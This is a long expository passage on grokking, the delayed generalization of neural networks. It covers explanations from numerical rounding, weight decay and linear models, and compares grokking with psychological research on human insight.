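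Kumar and colleagues also controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny weight changes can fit the data, so the features hardly change early on and the delay grows, while a small constant removes the delay. Adjusting the constant also made grokking shrink continuously to nothing in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used.

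This account partly overlaps with the efficiency account, since weight decay can help push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the process as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one, and notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. Whether the weight norm itself contributes to grokking is disputed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between the two as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear.

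### Rounding errors

Kumar and colleagues used squared error as the loss in their example. Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss most often used for choosing among answers, usually fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the way computers round numbers.

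In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Cross-entropy turns scores into probabilities, and once the right answer leads all the others by more than about 16 points, the computer rounds that answer's probability to 1. The loss becomes zero and the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer vanishes, so learning can stop before the network has generalized.

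Networks reach this point because, after memorization, training mostly makes the existing weights larger. That raises all the scores in proportion and lowers the loss, but it doesn't change a single answer. Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation with two changes to training:

- They replaced the step that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly and avoids the rounding. Networks then grokked without weight decay, while the norm of their weights increased substantially.
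- They removed the part of each update that only scales the weights. Networks then generalized quickly, without the long delay.

The team also replaced the usual input format, in which each of the 113 numbers has its own slot, with a random 14-digit binary code for each number. This made memorizing harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. So modular addition doesn't always produce the delay in test accuracy, which depends on the combination of task, input format and training method.

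Rounding can also create jumps. Long training runs without weight decay often have "slingshots", which are sudden, recurring spikes in the training loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that each spike in their modular division runs came with a step up in test accuracy. In their account, rounding removes the gradient for the right answer but not the tiny gradients for the wrong ones, and this imbalance makes some of the network's internal values grow exponentially. Eventually the lead on some examples falls below the rounding threshold again and the missing gradient reappears. The optimizer, the program that sets the size of each update, has by then adapted to tiny gradients, so it takes a step about 50 times larger than the last.

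Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes. In these runs, then, a step in the test curve can reflect the number format as much as anything about the task. OpenAI's famous run was also on division modulo 97 without weight decay, so the same effect could have contributed to its late rise, though Liu and colleagues did not re-examine that run.

### Predicting the length of the delay

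The efficiency account explains why a network should switch circuits but not how long it takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for runs with weight decay:

delay ∝ (1/γ) × log(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem is the squared norm of the weights when the network has just memorized its training set, and V_post is the squared norm after it has grokked. The rate γ is how fast the weights shrink. For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate (the size of each update) multiplied by the strength of weight decay. For the main optimizer in the experiments, γ is at least that large.

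The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step. In the experiments, the squared norm had to shrink by a ratio of between 7.5 and 28.5. If γ is 0.001, the formula gives about 2,000 steps for the smallest ratio and 3,350 for the largest. The law holds only up to a constant factor, so the actual step counts could be higher or lower.

Over 293 runs, the delay scaled with weight decay and learning rate much as the formula predicts. At the moment of memorization, the team could also estimate how long the delay would be, with an average error of about 35 percent. This partly provides the forecast that Nanda and colleagues lacked, though a prediction of 10,000 steps would typically be off by thousands.

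The law also correctly predicted no delay for 15 sparse parity runs, in which the norm was larger after training than at memorization. But Barak and colleagues did find grokking on sparse parity, so whether a delay occurs depends on the setup as well as the task.

The law may not be general. It covers only training with weight decay, so it doesn't apply to the runs in which Kumar's and Prieto's teams found grokking with a rising norm. Its proof also assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights around a solution that fits the training data. Truong and colleagues would need a far wider network than the one they used to guarantee this, and they rely instead on how closely the measured norms follow an exponential curve. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking starts when a similar approximation, made around the starting weights, stops working.

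Delays also vary between runs. Manir and Rupa found a roughly tenfold spread when they changed only the random starting point. With the learning rate and weight decay fixed, the law could explain that only if the norm ratio in the slow run were roughly the tenth power of the ratio in the fast one. The law may not apply to their simpler network and different optimizer, but such a spread would be hard to explain with any formula based mainly on the training settings.

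*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) gives another reason to be careful about single runs. Changing only how the computer rounds numbers changed whether a network grokked for 16 to 19 percent of random starting points, while the overall share that grokked stayed the same. Ootani also varied the task, using small tables in which the code for what each symbol stood for could differ between the first and second positions. With the same optimizer, learning rate and weight decay, all 12 networks with 50 million weights grokked when the two codes agreed. When the codes differed by four swaps, none of them did within the step limit, though 7 out of 12 networks with 12,000 weights did. Weight decay and learning rate alone can't explain the difference between matching and swapped codes, so some of the delay must come from the task.

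### Gradual growth or a phase transition

Nanda's and Barak's teams showed that the solution a network ends up with can gain strength over thousands of steps while the visible scores stay flat. This goes beyond the trivial sense in which all training is gradual, that each step changes the weights only a little. They studied small networks on modular addition and sparse parity, where they knew what the final solution looked like and could measure its parts. They did not show that the growth is steady, or that every part of a network changes this way.

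In image classification, at least one internal change is abrupt. *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* reports that the representational geometry, meaning how the network's internal responses to different images are arranged, changed at the same time as the jump in test performance. A measure of how easily the responses to different categories can be separated rose rapidly just as generalization began, but did not rise sharply when generalization was not delayed. The paper also reports that the networks left the lazy regime well before the jump, which doesn't fit the idea that the jump marks the start of feature learning.

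This is the clearest evidence against a purely gradual picture. But how easily categories can be separated inside a network is closely related to its accuracy at classifying images, so it's not very surprising that the two rise together. The early departure from the lazy regime could be a sign of hidden preparation, like the restricted loss in modular addition.

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) uses information theory to describe grokking as a phase transition. The study measured synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly beyond what their members carry separately, in networks trained on addition modulo 97. With weak weight decay, synergy rose, fell back, and then rose rapidly before the network generalized. The early synergy peak appeared in runs that later grokked and was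 missing when weight decay was too strong for grokking, so it might help predict grokking without knowledge of the final circuit.

Clauw and colleagues call these findings preliminary. When they trained only the high-synergy neurons, the results were often fairly similar to those from training the remaining neurons. Nanda and colleagues also found a measure that changes before test accuracy does, so the two teams disagree more about what to call the process than about what happens.

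Internal change can also have a turning point that the loss doesn't show. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next value in a series. They measured how well a compact summary of the network's activity predicted its own next state, minus the sum of how well each neuron predicted that state. This difference fell and then rose, while the prediction loss fell steadily throughout. They found a similar dip and rise in brain recordings from rats learning a maze.

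In physics, a phase transition is a qualitative change in a system's state when a controlled quantity, such as temperature, crosses a threshold. The closest match in grokking research is Varma and colleagues' experiment on ungrokking, where the controlled quantity is the number of training examples. Around a critical size, a small change in that number determines whether the network generalizes almost perfectly or hardly at all after training. This threshold concerns the network's final state, and the network could still change slowly and continuously during training.

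## Delayed generalization in linear models

Networks that grok modular addition build new internal features during training. A linear model can't do this, because it only multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so it has no hidden layers in which a circuit could form. Linear models can still start to generalize long after they fit the training data, so this delay alone is not enough to show insight or understanding.

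### A student copying its teacher

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, built what their subtitle calls "A Solvable Model that Groks without Understanding". In it, a student model learns to match a teacher, a fixed list of random weights whose outputs count as the right answers. The student starts from different random weights and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. The inputs are also random, and each contains 1,000 numbers in the main experiments. The model is simple enough to calculate the training and generalization losses at every step, and the simulations matched these calculations without any adjustable parameters.

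The training loss and the test loss both measure how far the student's weights are from the teacher's, but the same error can affect them differently. In a limited set of random examples, some combinations of the input numbers vary a lot and others, by chance, hardly vary at all. An error in a combination that hardly varies has little effect on the student's training answers, so gradient descent corrects it very slowly. In new inputs, every combination varies equally, so the same error adds much more to the test loss.

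The size of the gap depends mainly on r, the number of input numbers divided by the number of training examples. If r is below 1, then late in training

test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)²

The test loss is about twice the training loss with ten examples per input dimension (r = 0.1), and about 380 times the training loss at r = 0.9. Both losses then shrink at the same rate, so the delay is the time the test loss takes to fall by that factor. For a learning rate of 0.01 and a very strict standard of correctness, the formula gives a delay of about 40 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9.

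Above r = 1, there are fewer examples than weights, and some combinations of inputs don't vary in the training data. Without weight decay, the test loss then levels off above zero. At r = 1.5, it stops at a third of its starting value.

### How a threshold makes a jump

Training and test loss both fall smoothly in this model, so the jump in accuracy has to come from how accuracy is defined. The student outputs a number that almost never matches the target exactly, so Levi and his co-authors followed an earlier grokking study and counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold.

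For example, suppose the test errors are normally distributed around zero, and an answer counts as right if it is off by less than ε in either direction. The standard deviation of the errors starts at 64ε and halves every 1,000 steps. Suppose also that the training errors are always 16 times smaller, which is the late-training gap when r is about 0.88.

| Step | Spread of test errors | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
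|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64ε | 1% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 16ε | 5% | 68% |
| 3,000 | 8ε | 10% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 4ε | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 2ε | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 6,000 | ε | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 7,000 | ε/2 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Over the first 4,000 steps, the spread of the test errors falls by 94 percent, but test accuracy reaches only 20 percent. Over the next 3,000, accuracy rises to 95 percent. The student's errors halve at the same steady rate throughout, and accuracy rises steeply only because the typical error passes the threshold ε. With a threshold of 64ε, test accuracy would start at 68 percent and reach 95 percent by step 1,000, with almost no delay.

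Kumar and colleagues saw this when they plotted a single run of a student-teacher task with several thresholds. The run seemed to grok with some thresholds and not with others. Its test loss followed its training loss throughout.

Levi's team reached the same conclusion about their own model, writing that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold". They called the apparent grokking an artifact of how accuracy is defined. They are right about the jump in accuracy, but the lag is real, because the test loss does trail the training loss, sometimes by a long way.

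In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) compare this effect of the accuracy measure to the debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger, partly because of how researchers score them. They also argue that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets, and that researchers get it on other data by making the starting weights much larger. The second point is less settled, because later papers cite several reports of grokking in language models.

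### Grokking a rule that always gives zero

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that the lag before generalization can be made arbitrarily long in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The proof covers students with many more weights than training examples. Levi's team had also looked at weight decay, but without formal proofs.

In the simplest case Xu and his co-authors studied, the teacher outputs 0 for every input. The student starts with random weights. The training examples constrain only some combinations of these weights, and gradient descent quickly corrects those, so the student outputs 0 on every training example. The other combinations don't affect the training outputs, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values, and they cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay can remove them, and it does so slowly.

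The student shows a grokking curve even though the rule contains nothing to discover. It improves on unseen cases because the noise left over from its initial weights fades. A small nonlinear network trained on the same zero rule showed the same delay.

The full theorem covers any rule the student can represent. With the paper's default settings (100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001), the bounds imply that the student fits the training data within roughly 1,500 steps and generalizes no sooner than about step 12,000. Halving the weight decay doubles the second number and leaves the first about the same. Enough weight decay removes the delay, and larger starting weights lengthen it only logarithmically.

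The threshold argument doesn't apply to this result, because the delay appears in the squared loss itself. The decline is still gradual, though. With those settings, the part of the test loss that comes from the leftover weights halves about every 3,500 steps throughout training. This steady decline looks like a long plateau followed by a fall when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, as they usually are in grokking curves.

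A linear model can also have the features it needs to solve a task and never grok. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, gave a linear model waves of the kind that appear in the Fourier multiplication algorithm and trained it to subtract modulo 97. With few waves, it generalized without delay. As they added more, its best accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 100 percent to 7 percent. No run memorized first and generalized later. With 4,225 waves the model reached 18.5 percent, but when the team switched off all but 1,089 of them, it reached 100 percent.

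This is consistent with the ridge regression theorem, which applies only when weight decay is small enough. Kam and colleagues used a single, larger value, and they expect the delay to return as weight decay approaches zero. Together, these results mean that the same type of model can learn a rule it can represent immediately, late or never, depending on the features and settings.

### Learning the feature before the accuracy shows it

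In the zero-rule example, the student only has to learn to stop adding noise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a case with a real signal. Each input contains one faint number that always reveals the right label, along with hundreds of random numbers unrelated to the label. The model is linear in its inputs, but the weight on the faint number is the product of two trained weights, so that product grows slowly at first.

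The random numbers happen to correlate with the labels in a small training set, and the model uses them to reach high training accuracy quickly. The weight on the faint signal builds up much later. Test accuracy then depends on how large that weight is compared with the weights on the random numbers. Gning and Dohmatob therefore treat fitting the data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as events with separate timing.

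The last two can be far apart when there are almost as many noise inputs as examples. In one of their setups, with 395 noise inputs and 400 examples, their formulas imply that test accuracy is only about 54 percent when the useful weight is halfway to its final value, and about 67 percent when it is 80 percent of the way there. Test accuracy reaches 95 percent when the weight is about 94 percent of the way there. Someone watching only the accuracy would therefore think the model learned the feature much later than it did.

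All of this can happen without weight decay. Weight decay changes the length of the delay, and too much of it keeps the model from ever reaching the target. The late rise in this model does reflect learning something useful, so the model is a better analogy for modular addition than the zero rule is. But the useful feature is in the input from the start, and the model only has to give it more weight. The authors propose studying models that must discover their features as the next step.

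The choice of test points also affects whether generalization looks delayed. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of points with a straight line. Late in training, the few points nearest the line determine where it goes. If one group has more of them, they push the line off centre, and it takes a very long time to drift back. Accuracy was nearly perfect within about 100 passes through the data on test points spread evenly over the whole area, but on test points close to the line it rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 passes. Here the delay appears in ordinary right-or-wrong accuracy with no adjustable threshold, though Vedantam and colleagues say they don't see grokking "in its usual form".

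### The reply from modular addition

A defender of the stronger reading can point out that modular addition doesn't behave like the threshold example, because the test loss also fell suddenly in the network that Nanda's team analyzed. Kumar and colleagues distinguish grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss, in which the test loss stays high or rises while the training loss falls, and only comes down later. Their student-teacher run shows that grokking in accuracy can occur without grokking in loss, though grokking in loss brings grokking in accuracy with it. Modular arithmetic meets the stricter standard of grokking in loss.

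The threshold argument can't explain away grokking in modular addition, though the threshold does affect how the curve looks. When Kumar's team trained a network on modular addition, the network got every training sum right by about epoch 2,000, when its training loss was about 0.06. Its test accuracy rose between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, as its test loss fell below the same level.

Ridge regression also meets the stricter standard, even when the rule to be learned always gives zero, so meeting it doesn't show that a model has learned a new algorithm. The loss curve can't distinguish learning a new algorithm from the fading of random weights. In modular addition, the evidence for a new algorithm is the waves found inside the network and what happens when researchers delete them.

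In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) show that training loss can stay nearly flat while a network learns to generalize. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a period they had fixed in advance, from step 4,500 to step 12,000. Throughout this period, every network got all its training sums right, and the training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90 percent, and the share of the hidden layer's activity that depended only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 2 to 12 percent.

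New output layers, fitted to the hidden layer at various points in training using only the training sums, passed 90 percent accuracy on held-out sums more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The hidden layer already contained what was needed, but the network's own output layer was not yet using it. The training method was unusual because its fixed-length updates keep the weights moving even when the loss is flat, so ordinary training may show the effect less clearly. A plain linear student couldn't show the effect, because it has no hidden layer to change.

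A grokking curve shows only that performance on unseen cases improved long after the model had fitted its training examples, so something that affects that performance was still changing. Finding out what changed requires examining the model's internals, or at least varying the threshold, the weight decay and the test set to see whether the delay persists.

The linear results don't show that grokked networks lack understanding, either. By the end of a successful run, Levi's student has practically the same weights as its teacher and answers new inputs correctly. If having the general rule is enough for understanding, the student understands, despite the paper's subtitle. The student never switches from one way of answering to another, and the argument in the paper itself is about that switch.

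## Whether grokking has the marks of insight

A grokking curve alone can't show that anything like insight took place, so the comparison needs the other signs that psychologists look for. *Deconstructing Insight* (Sandkühler and Bhattacharya, 2008) lists four: the solver gets stuck (impasse), starts to represent the problem in a new way (restructuring), gains a deeper understanding as a result, and finally has an "Aha!" feeling that the solution is both sudden and obvious. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same task and looked for three behavioural signs of insight: performance improves abruptly, after a delay that varies from person to person, and only in some people.

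The marks of insight to look for in grokking are impasse, restructuring, a sudden solution, the aha feeling, and occurrence in only some solvers. Understanding is a separate claim about the network's final state. *Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016) reports that psychologists disagree about whether any particular condition is necessary or sufficient for insight, so these marks don't provide a simple pass-or-fail test for a network.

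Their example of insight is Wagner Dodge, a firefighter who parachuted into Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949. The fire was much worse than his crew expected and was about to trap them, and none of their usual routines could help. Dodge suddenly thought of burning a patch of vegetation and standing in the ashes, where the main fire would have no fuel. He had never heard of anyone doing this, but it saved his life.

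### Impasse

Dodge knew he was in trouble, but a network on the plateau has no signal that anything is wrong. It gets every training sum right by memorizing the answers, and only the researchers see its mistakes on the held-out sums.

Some plateaus look more like being stuck. When Barak's sparse parity networks received fresh examples at every step, they got about half of them wrong for most of the run, so the failure did show up in the training signal. But those runs weren't grokking in the strict sense.

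The missing impasse doesn't rule out insight, because psychologists also study insights that come without one. Löwe's participants already had a way of doing their task when some of them noticed a better one. The children in Siegler and Stern (1998), *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, could already do the arithmetic and found a quicker method. Even with classic puzzles, people don't always have one long impasse. In an online experiment with a puzzle about moving sticks, most participants searched and reached an impasse several times.

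Finding a better method is a closer human parallel to grokking than escaping from an impasse, because the network already has a method that works on its whole training set. The parallel is inexact because a child who does the arithmetic the long way still gets new problems right, though slowly, while a network that has memorized part of a table gets new sums wrong.

### Restructuring

In the nine-dot problem, a person has to connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. People tend to assume the lines must stay inside the square, and can't solve the problem until they drop that assumption. The dots and rules stay the same, but the solver now sees different possible moves.

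For a long time, psychologists had no way of measuring restructuring apart from the solution it was supposed to explain. Durso, Rea and Dayton, in *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight*, tried to provide one in 1994. In their puzzle, a man orders water in a bar, and the bartender responds by aiming a shotgun at him. The man thanks the bartender and leaves, and the solver has to work out why. Participants could ask yes-or-no questions for up to two hours. (The man has hiccups, and the fright cures them.)

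Afterwards, participants rated how closely related the words were in every pair among 14 words, 91 pairs in all. The team turned each group's average ratings into a map of linked words and measured the distance between each pair by counting the links separating them. The solvers' distances had zero correlation with the non-solvers'. "Remedy" and "relieved" were at the centre of the solvers' map, while words from the story, such as "man" and "bartender", were at the centre of the non-solvers'. Each group had only six people, so some of the difference could be noise.

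Liu, Kitouni and colleagues measured something comparable in a small network they built (*Towards Understanding Grokking*, 2022). The network gives each number a position and adds the positions of the two numbers it receives. A second trained part, the decoder, turns the total into an answer. If the positions of 5 and 9 have the same total as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also get 5 + 9 right without having seen it.

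The team calculated what share of all possible matches like this one held in a given network. The share is 1 when the numbers are evenly spaced and almost always 0 when they are placed randomly. The accuracy the team predicted from the positions agreed well with the network's actual accuracy. In a transformer learning modular addition, its codes for the numbers became organized at the same time as it generalized.

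The numbers inside these networks come to stand in new relations to one another, which is close to what Durso and colleagues measured in people. Restructuring is the mark of insight that fits grokking best, but it isn't specific to grokking. Liu and colleagues could remove the delay by tuning the training settings and still get a network that generalized. Linear students can show the delay even though they have no hidden layer to reorganize.

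People and networks also start with different knowledge. Zander and colleagues describe insight as recombining what the solver already knows, and Dodge already knew that a fire needs fuel. Nanda's network started from random weights, and by the plateau it had learned only its training sums.

### The aha feeling, and who has it

Zander and colleagues cite a definition of the aha experience as a sudden, unexpected understanding that comes with ease, positive feelings and confidence that the solution is right. Nobody has shown that a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 has anything like this experience. Löwe and colleagues leave feelings out of their comparison and make claims only about behaviour.

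Whether grokking counts as insight depends partly on the definition. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) proposed defining insight by how close solvers feel to the solution as they work. That definition excludes grokking, because the network doesn't report how close it feels. Other psychologists question whether every insight comes with an aha experience.

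The shotgun puzzle gives a reason not to rely on the feeling. Another six participants worked on it for ten minutes and then heard the answer from the experimenters. They had the aha reaction, but their map of words had a correlation of 0.38 with the non-solvers' map and only 0.13 with the solvers', and it had no link between "surprise" and "remedy", the key to the solution. With so few people, the difference between the correlations was only marginally significant. Still, the result suggests that people can have the feeling without the restructuring, which makes it easier to accept that a system could restructure without the feeling.

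Insight also comes to some people and not to others. Grokking is similar, since one of Manir and Rupa's five runs had still not generalized when they stopped it. This is weak evidence of a likeness, because people also fail to solve some ordinary problems. The students in Metcalfe and Wiebe's second experiment solved 34 percent of the insight problems and 55 percent of the algebra problems.

### Solving a problem and practising it

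A person has an insight while working on a problem. A grokked network answers a sum in one pass through its layers, with its weights fixed. The optimizer changes those weights during training, over many passes through the same data. Nanda's network went through its roughly 3,800 training sums about 10,000 times before it could do nearly all the others. In Siegler and Stern's study, even the children with the most practice on the relevant kind of problem saw only about 110 such problems over seven weekly sessions.

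In an online discussion of the modular addition work, a reader asked its lead author, Neel Nanda, how grokking relates to human learning. The reader thought that human aha moments depend on which hypotheses people have available as well as how many examples they see, since people catch on faster when someone describes the pattern.

Nanda replied that the shared name "could just be a vague analogy". He didn't claim to understand neuroscience, but he did see some likeness. When he learns something, he is confused at first, then half sees a fuzzy structure, and eventually things click into place. He guessed that useful explanations get reinforced faster as they become more useful, which could produce the feeling of a click.

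He was more doubtful that people learn the way his networks do, which he described as "stare at the same data points a bunch of times until things click". He also pointed out that he trains his networks from scratch, while he seems to fit a new problem into structures already in his mind.

A commenter answered that, at least for language, the two aren't so different. When the commenter meets an unknown foreign word, they try to remember earlier encounters with it. With three remembered sentences and the new one, they may be able to work out the meaning from what the sentences have in common. Another comment describes working out, at a very young age, how the digits of whole numbers change by looking at a long list of them, and how rewarding that was.

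The foreign-word example shows that people go back over old cases. But a learner who can work out a word from four sentences already understands most of the other words in them, which supports Nanda's point about existing structures. Repetition alone plays a much larger part in grokking.

### The argument from continuity

The main argument against the likeness concerns suddenness:

1. Insight is a discontinuous process.
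2. Grokking is continuous underneath.
3. So grokking is not insight.

The second premise rests mainly on Nanda and colleagues' finding that most of the addition circuit forms while test scores are flat. The premise is reasonable for modular addition but less certain for image classifiers, where at least one internal measure rises sharply. The first premise is about people, and psychologists have tested it in several ways.

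A solver's process is sudden if their representation of the problem changes all at once. Performance is sudden if right answers start abruptly, whatever happened beforehand. Awareness is sudden if the solver has no sense of getting closer and then knows the answer. The argument depends on a sudden process, but much of the human evidence is about performance or awareness.

### Evidence that insight is sudden

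Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people how close they felt to a solution while they worked. Every 15 seconds, participants marked a 3-centimetre line that ran from "cold" to "hot". One of the insight problems was about water lilies that double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days. On which day do they cover half of it? (The answer is day 59.)

The first experiment used data from 19 of 26 volunteers to compare five insight problems with five that people usually solve in steps. In the second, 39 students gave usable ratings on insight problems and school algebra. Ratings rose gradually before a correct answer to an algebra problem, but hardly at all before a correct answer to an insight problem.

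The difference was real but modest. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that ratings always climbed more steeply on the algebra problems, it was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A score of 0.35 means that when the same student had solved an insight problem and an algebra problem, the ratings climbed more steeply on the algebra problem about two times in three.

The students were also bad at predicting which insight problems they would solve:

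| | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share that students expected to solve | 59% | 73% |
| Share that they solved | 34% | 55% |
| Correlation between a student's own predictions and success | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between the problems' general difficulty and success | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that some insight problems were reliably harder than others, so success was predictable, although people could not predict their own success before attempting a problem.

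Metcalfe and Wiebe concluded that people solve insight problems in a sudden flash, "at least subjectively". The qualification matters because their warmth ratings measure only the progress a person notices. The choice of problems may also have contributed to the result, since the researchers felt free to leave out those that participants in earlier studies had described as a grind. A later study used similar ratings with 51 people who tried to explain 32 short videos of magic tricks, and found no difference in warmth between the tricks that people said they had solved by insight and the others.

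Training loss is the closest thing a grokking network has to a warmth rating, because it is the score that training is designed to improve. By that measure, the network is already "hot" once it has memorized the training set, long before it can solve sums it hasn't seen. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people's warmth ratings climbed more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones, so people can feel steady progress towards a mistake.

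*Sudden Insight* (Smith and Kounios, 1996) used speed-accuracy decomposition, a method that doesn't depend on what people say about their progress. In this method, which *The dynamics of cognition and action* introduced, participants answer some questions in their own time. On others, a signal interrupts them and they have to guess at once. If they have partial information at that point, their guesses should be better than chance.

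Smith and Kounios chose anagrams because solving one feels like an insight. In two experiments, they found little or no partial information, though every earlier study with the method had found some. Kounios and Smith reported the same pattern in a companion paper, *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing*, and suggested that it might be the strongest evidence so far for all-or-none processing.

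This is the best evidence here for discontinuity, but it concerns only information that a person can use to answer. Barak's sparse parity networks would probably also look discontinuous on the same test. If someone stopped one halfway along its plateau and treated its answers as forced guesses, the answers would be no better than chance, even though the relevant weights had been growing all along. So a lack of partial information in the answers doesn't rule out gradual change in the process that produces them.

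### Evidence of a hidden build-up

Bowers, Regehr and Balthazard (1990) showed people groups of three words. In some groups, all three words go with a fourth, as "mail", "lunch" and "tool" go with "box". Even when people couldn't find the fourth word, they picked out the connected groups more often than chance. In a later brain-imaging study with similar groups, *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, 19 participants also recognized unsolved groups as connected more often than the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

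The title of Macmillan's textbook figure *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental* overstates this result. Sensing that a solution exists is evidence of unconscious processing, but it doesn't show that the person was getting steadily closer to finding it.

Bowers's team also designed a task to track how people approach a solution. *The Accumulated Clues Task (ACT)* (Löffler and Topolinski, 2023) describes the original as 16 lists of 15 clue words, each list pointing to one solution word. Participants saw one clue at a time, guessed after each, and needed about ten on average. The first 12 clues in each list were rare associates of the solution, and the last three were more common ones.

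Löffler and Topolinski tested 100 people on a German version of the task, with 20 lists of clues that each pointed to one word. People solved 66 percent of the lists, and needed about nine clues for each one they solved. Many found the answer at the same one or two places in a list, where a few clues together gave them a strong hunch, such as "chimney", "brick" and "corporation" for "factory". People who missed the answer at those places were much less likely to find it later. So people can jump to an answer even when the evidence arrives gradually. The task also gives people new information at every step, while a grokking network receives the same examples over and over.

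Durso's team ran a second experiment that comes closer to measuring restructuring as it happens. Ten people rated pairs of words before and after hearing the shotgun puzzle, every ten minutes while they worked on it, and once they had solved it. The important pairs were "surprise" with "remedy" and "relieved" with "thank you", which only the solvers' map had linked in the first experiment.

People first rated these pairs as unrelated. Their ratings rose to an intermediate level before they solved the puzzle, then rose again at the solution. Eight of the ten people showed the early change and nine showed the later one, which rules out everyone jumping at a different time and only the average looking gradual. Durso and colleagues compare the solution to dynamite with "a long fuse".

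The sample is small, and the early change just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.055). People working on this puzzle also learn facts by asking questions, so some of the early change may come from new information. Being asked about "surprise" and "remedy" every ten minutes might have given them a hint, though the team mixed in other pairs to disguise these. But if the result holds, restructuring starts before the solver knows the answer, and the process isn't wholly discontinuous.

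Siegler and Stern's study separates performance from awareness most clearly. They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 7 − 7, which are quicker to solve if you notice that the sevens cancel out. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) reports that 31 of the 39 children tested didn't use this shortcut in the first session, and that these children continued for seven more weekly sessions.

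A child who answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they hadn't calculated was using the shortcut knowingly. If the child answered just as fast but claimed to have added and subtracted, the researchers counted this as unconscious use of the shortcut. Calculating usually took at least 8 seconds.

Almost 90 percent of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it knowingly. Children took 12 seconds on average to answer each of the three problems before their first unconscious use, and less than 3 seconds to answer the problem where that use occurred. Among the children who practised mostly on problems that allowed the shortcut, 80 percent could report it within five problems of first using it.

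So many of the children described the shortcut soon afterwards that they must have been able and willing to do so, which counts against the possibility that they had simply said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A week after discovering the shortcut, fewer than 35 percent of these children used it on each of the first four problems, though more than 90 percent were using it again by the end of the session.

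In these children, performance changed abruptly and awareness came later. It is harder to say whether the underlying process was abrupt. Most children went through an in-between stage of adding the first two numbers and then giving the answer without explicitly subtracting the third. Siegler and a colleague wrote a computer simulation in which attention shifts gradually and the shortcut interrupts the calculation earlier and earlier. The simulated child can describe the shortcut only once its activation passes a threshold. The simulation shows that gradual changes could produce the children's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that they did.

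### What is sudden in grokking

The first premise of the continuity argument remains open if it is read as a claim about process. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2021), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, call the evidence for sudden restructuring inconclusive and think restructuring may not always be sudden. Pat, Danek and Kenett (2026), in *Memory Restructuring as a Cognitive Mechanism of Insight*, still describe its timing as unclear. Some human insights seem to build up gradually, so a gradual build-up isn't enough to disqualify grokking as insight.

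A defender of the argument could reply that grokking is continuous at a deeper level, since each training step changes the weights only slightly. But the weights should then be compared with connections in the brain, and nobody in this debate has shown that Dodge's changed all at once. The studies of people measure ratings, guesses and answer times. The fair comparison is between representations of the problem. In people, these seem to change partly before the solution and partly with it. The same is true of Nanda's network, where the circuit formed during the plateau and cleanup came with the jump.

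Grokking looks most like insight in its performance, but even there it is slow. Cleanup in Nanda's network took thousands of epochs, while the children went from taking 12 seconds on one problem to under 3 on the next.

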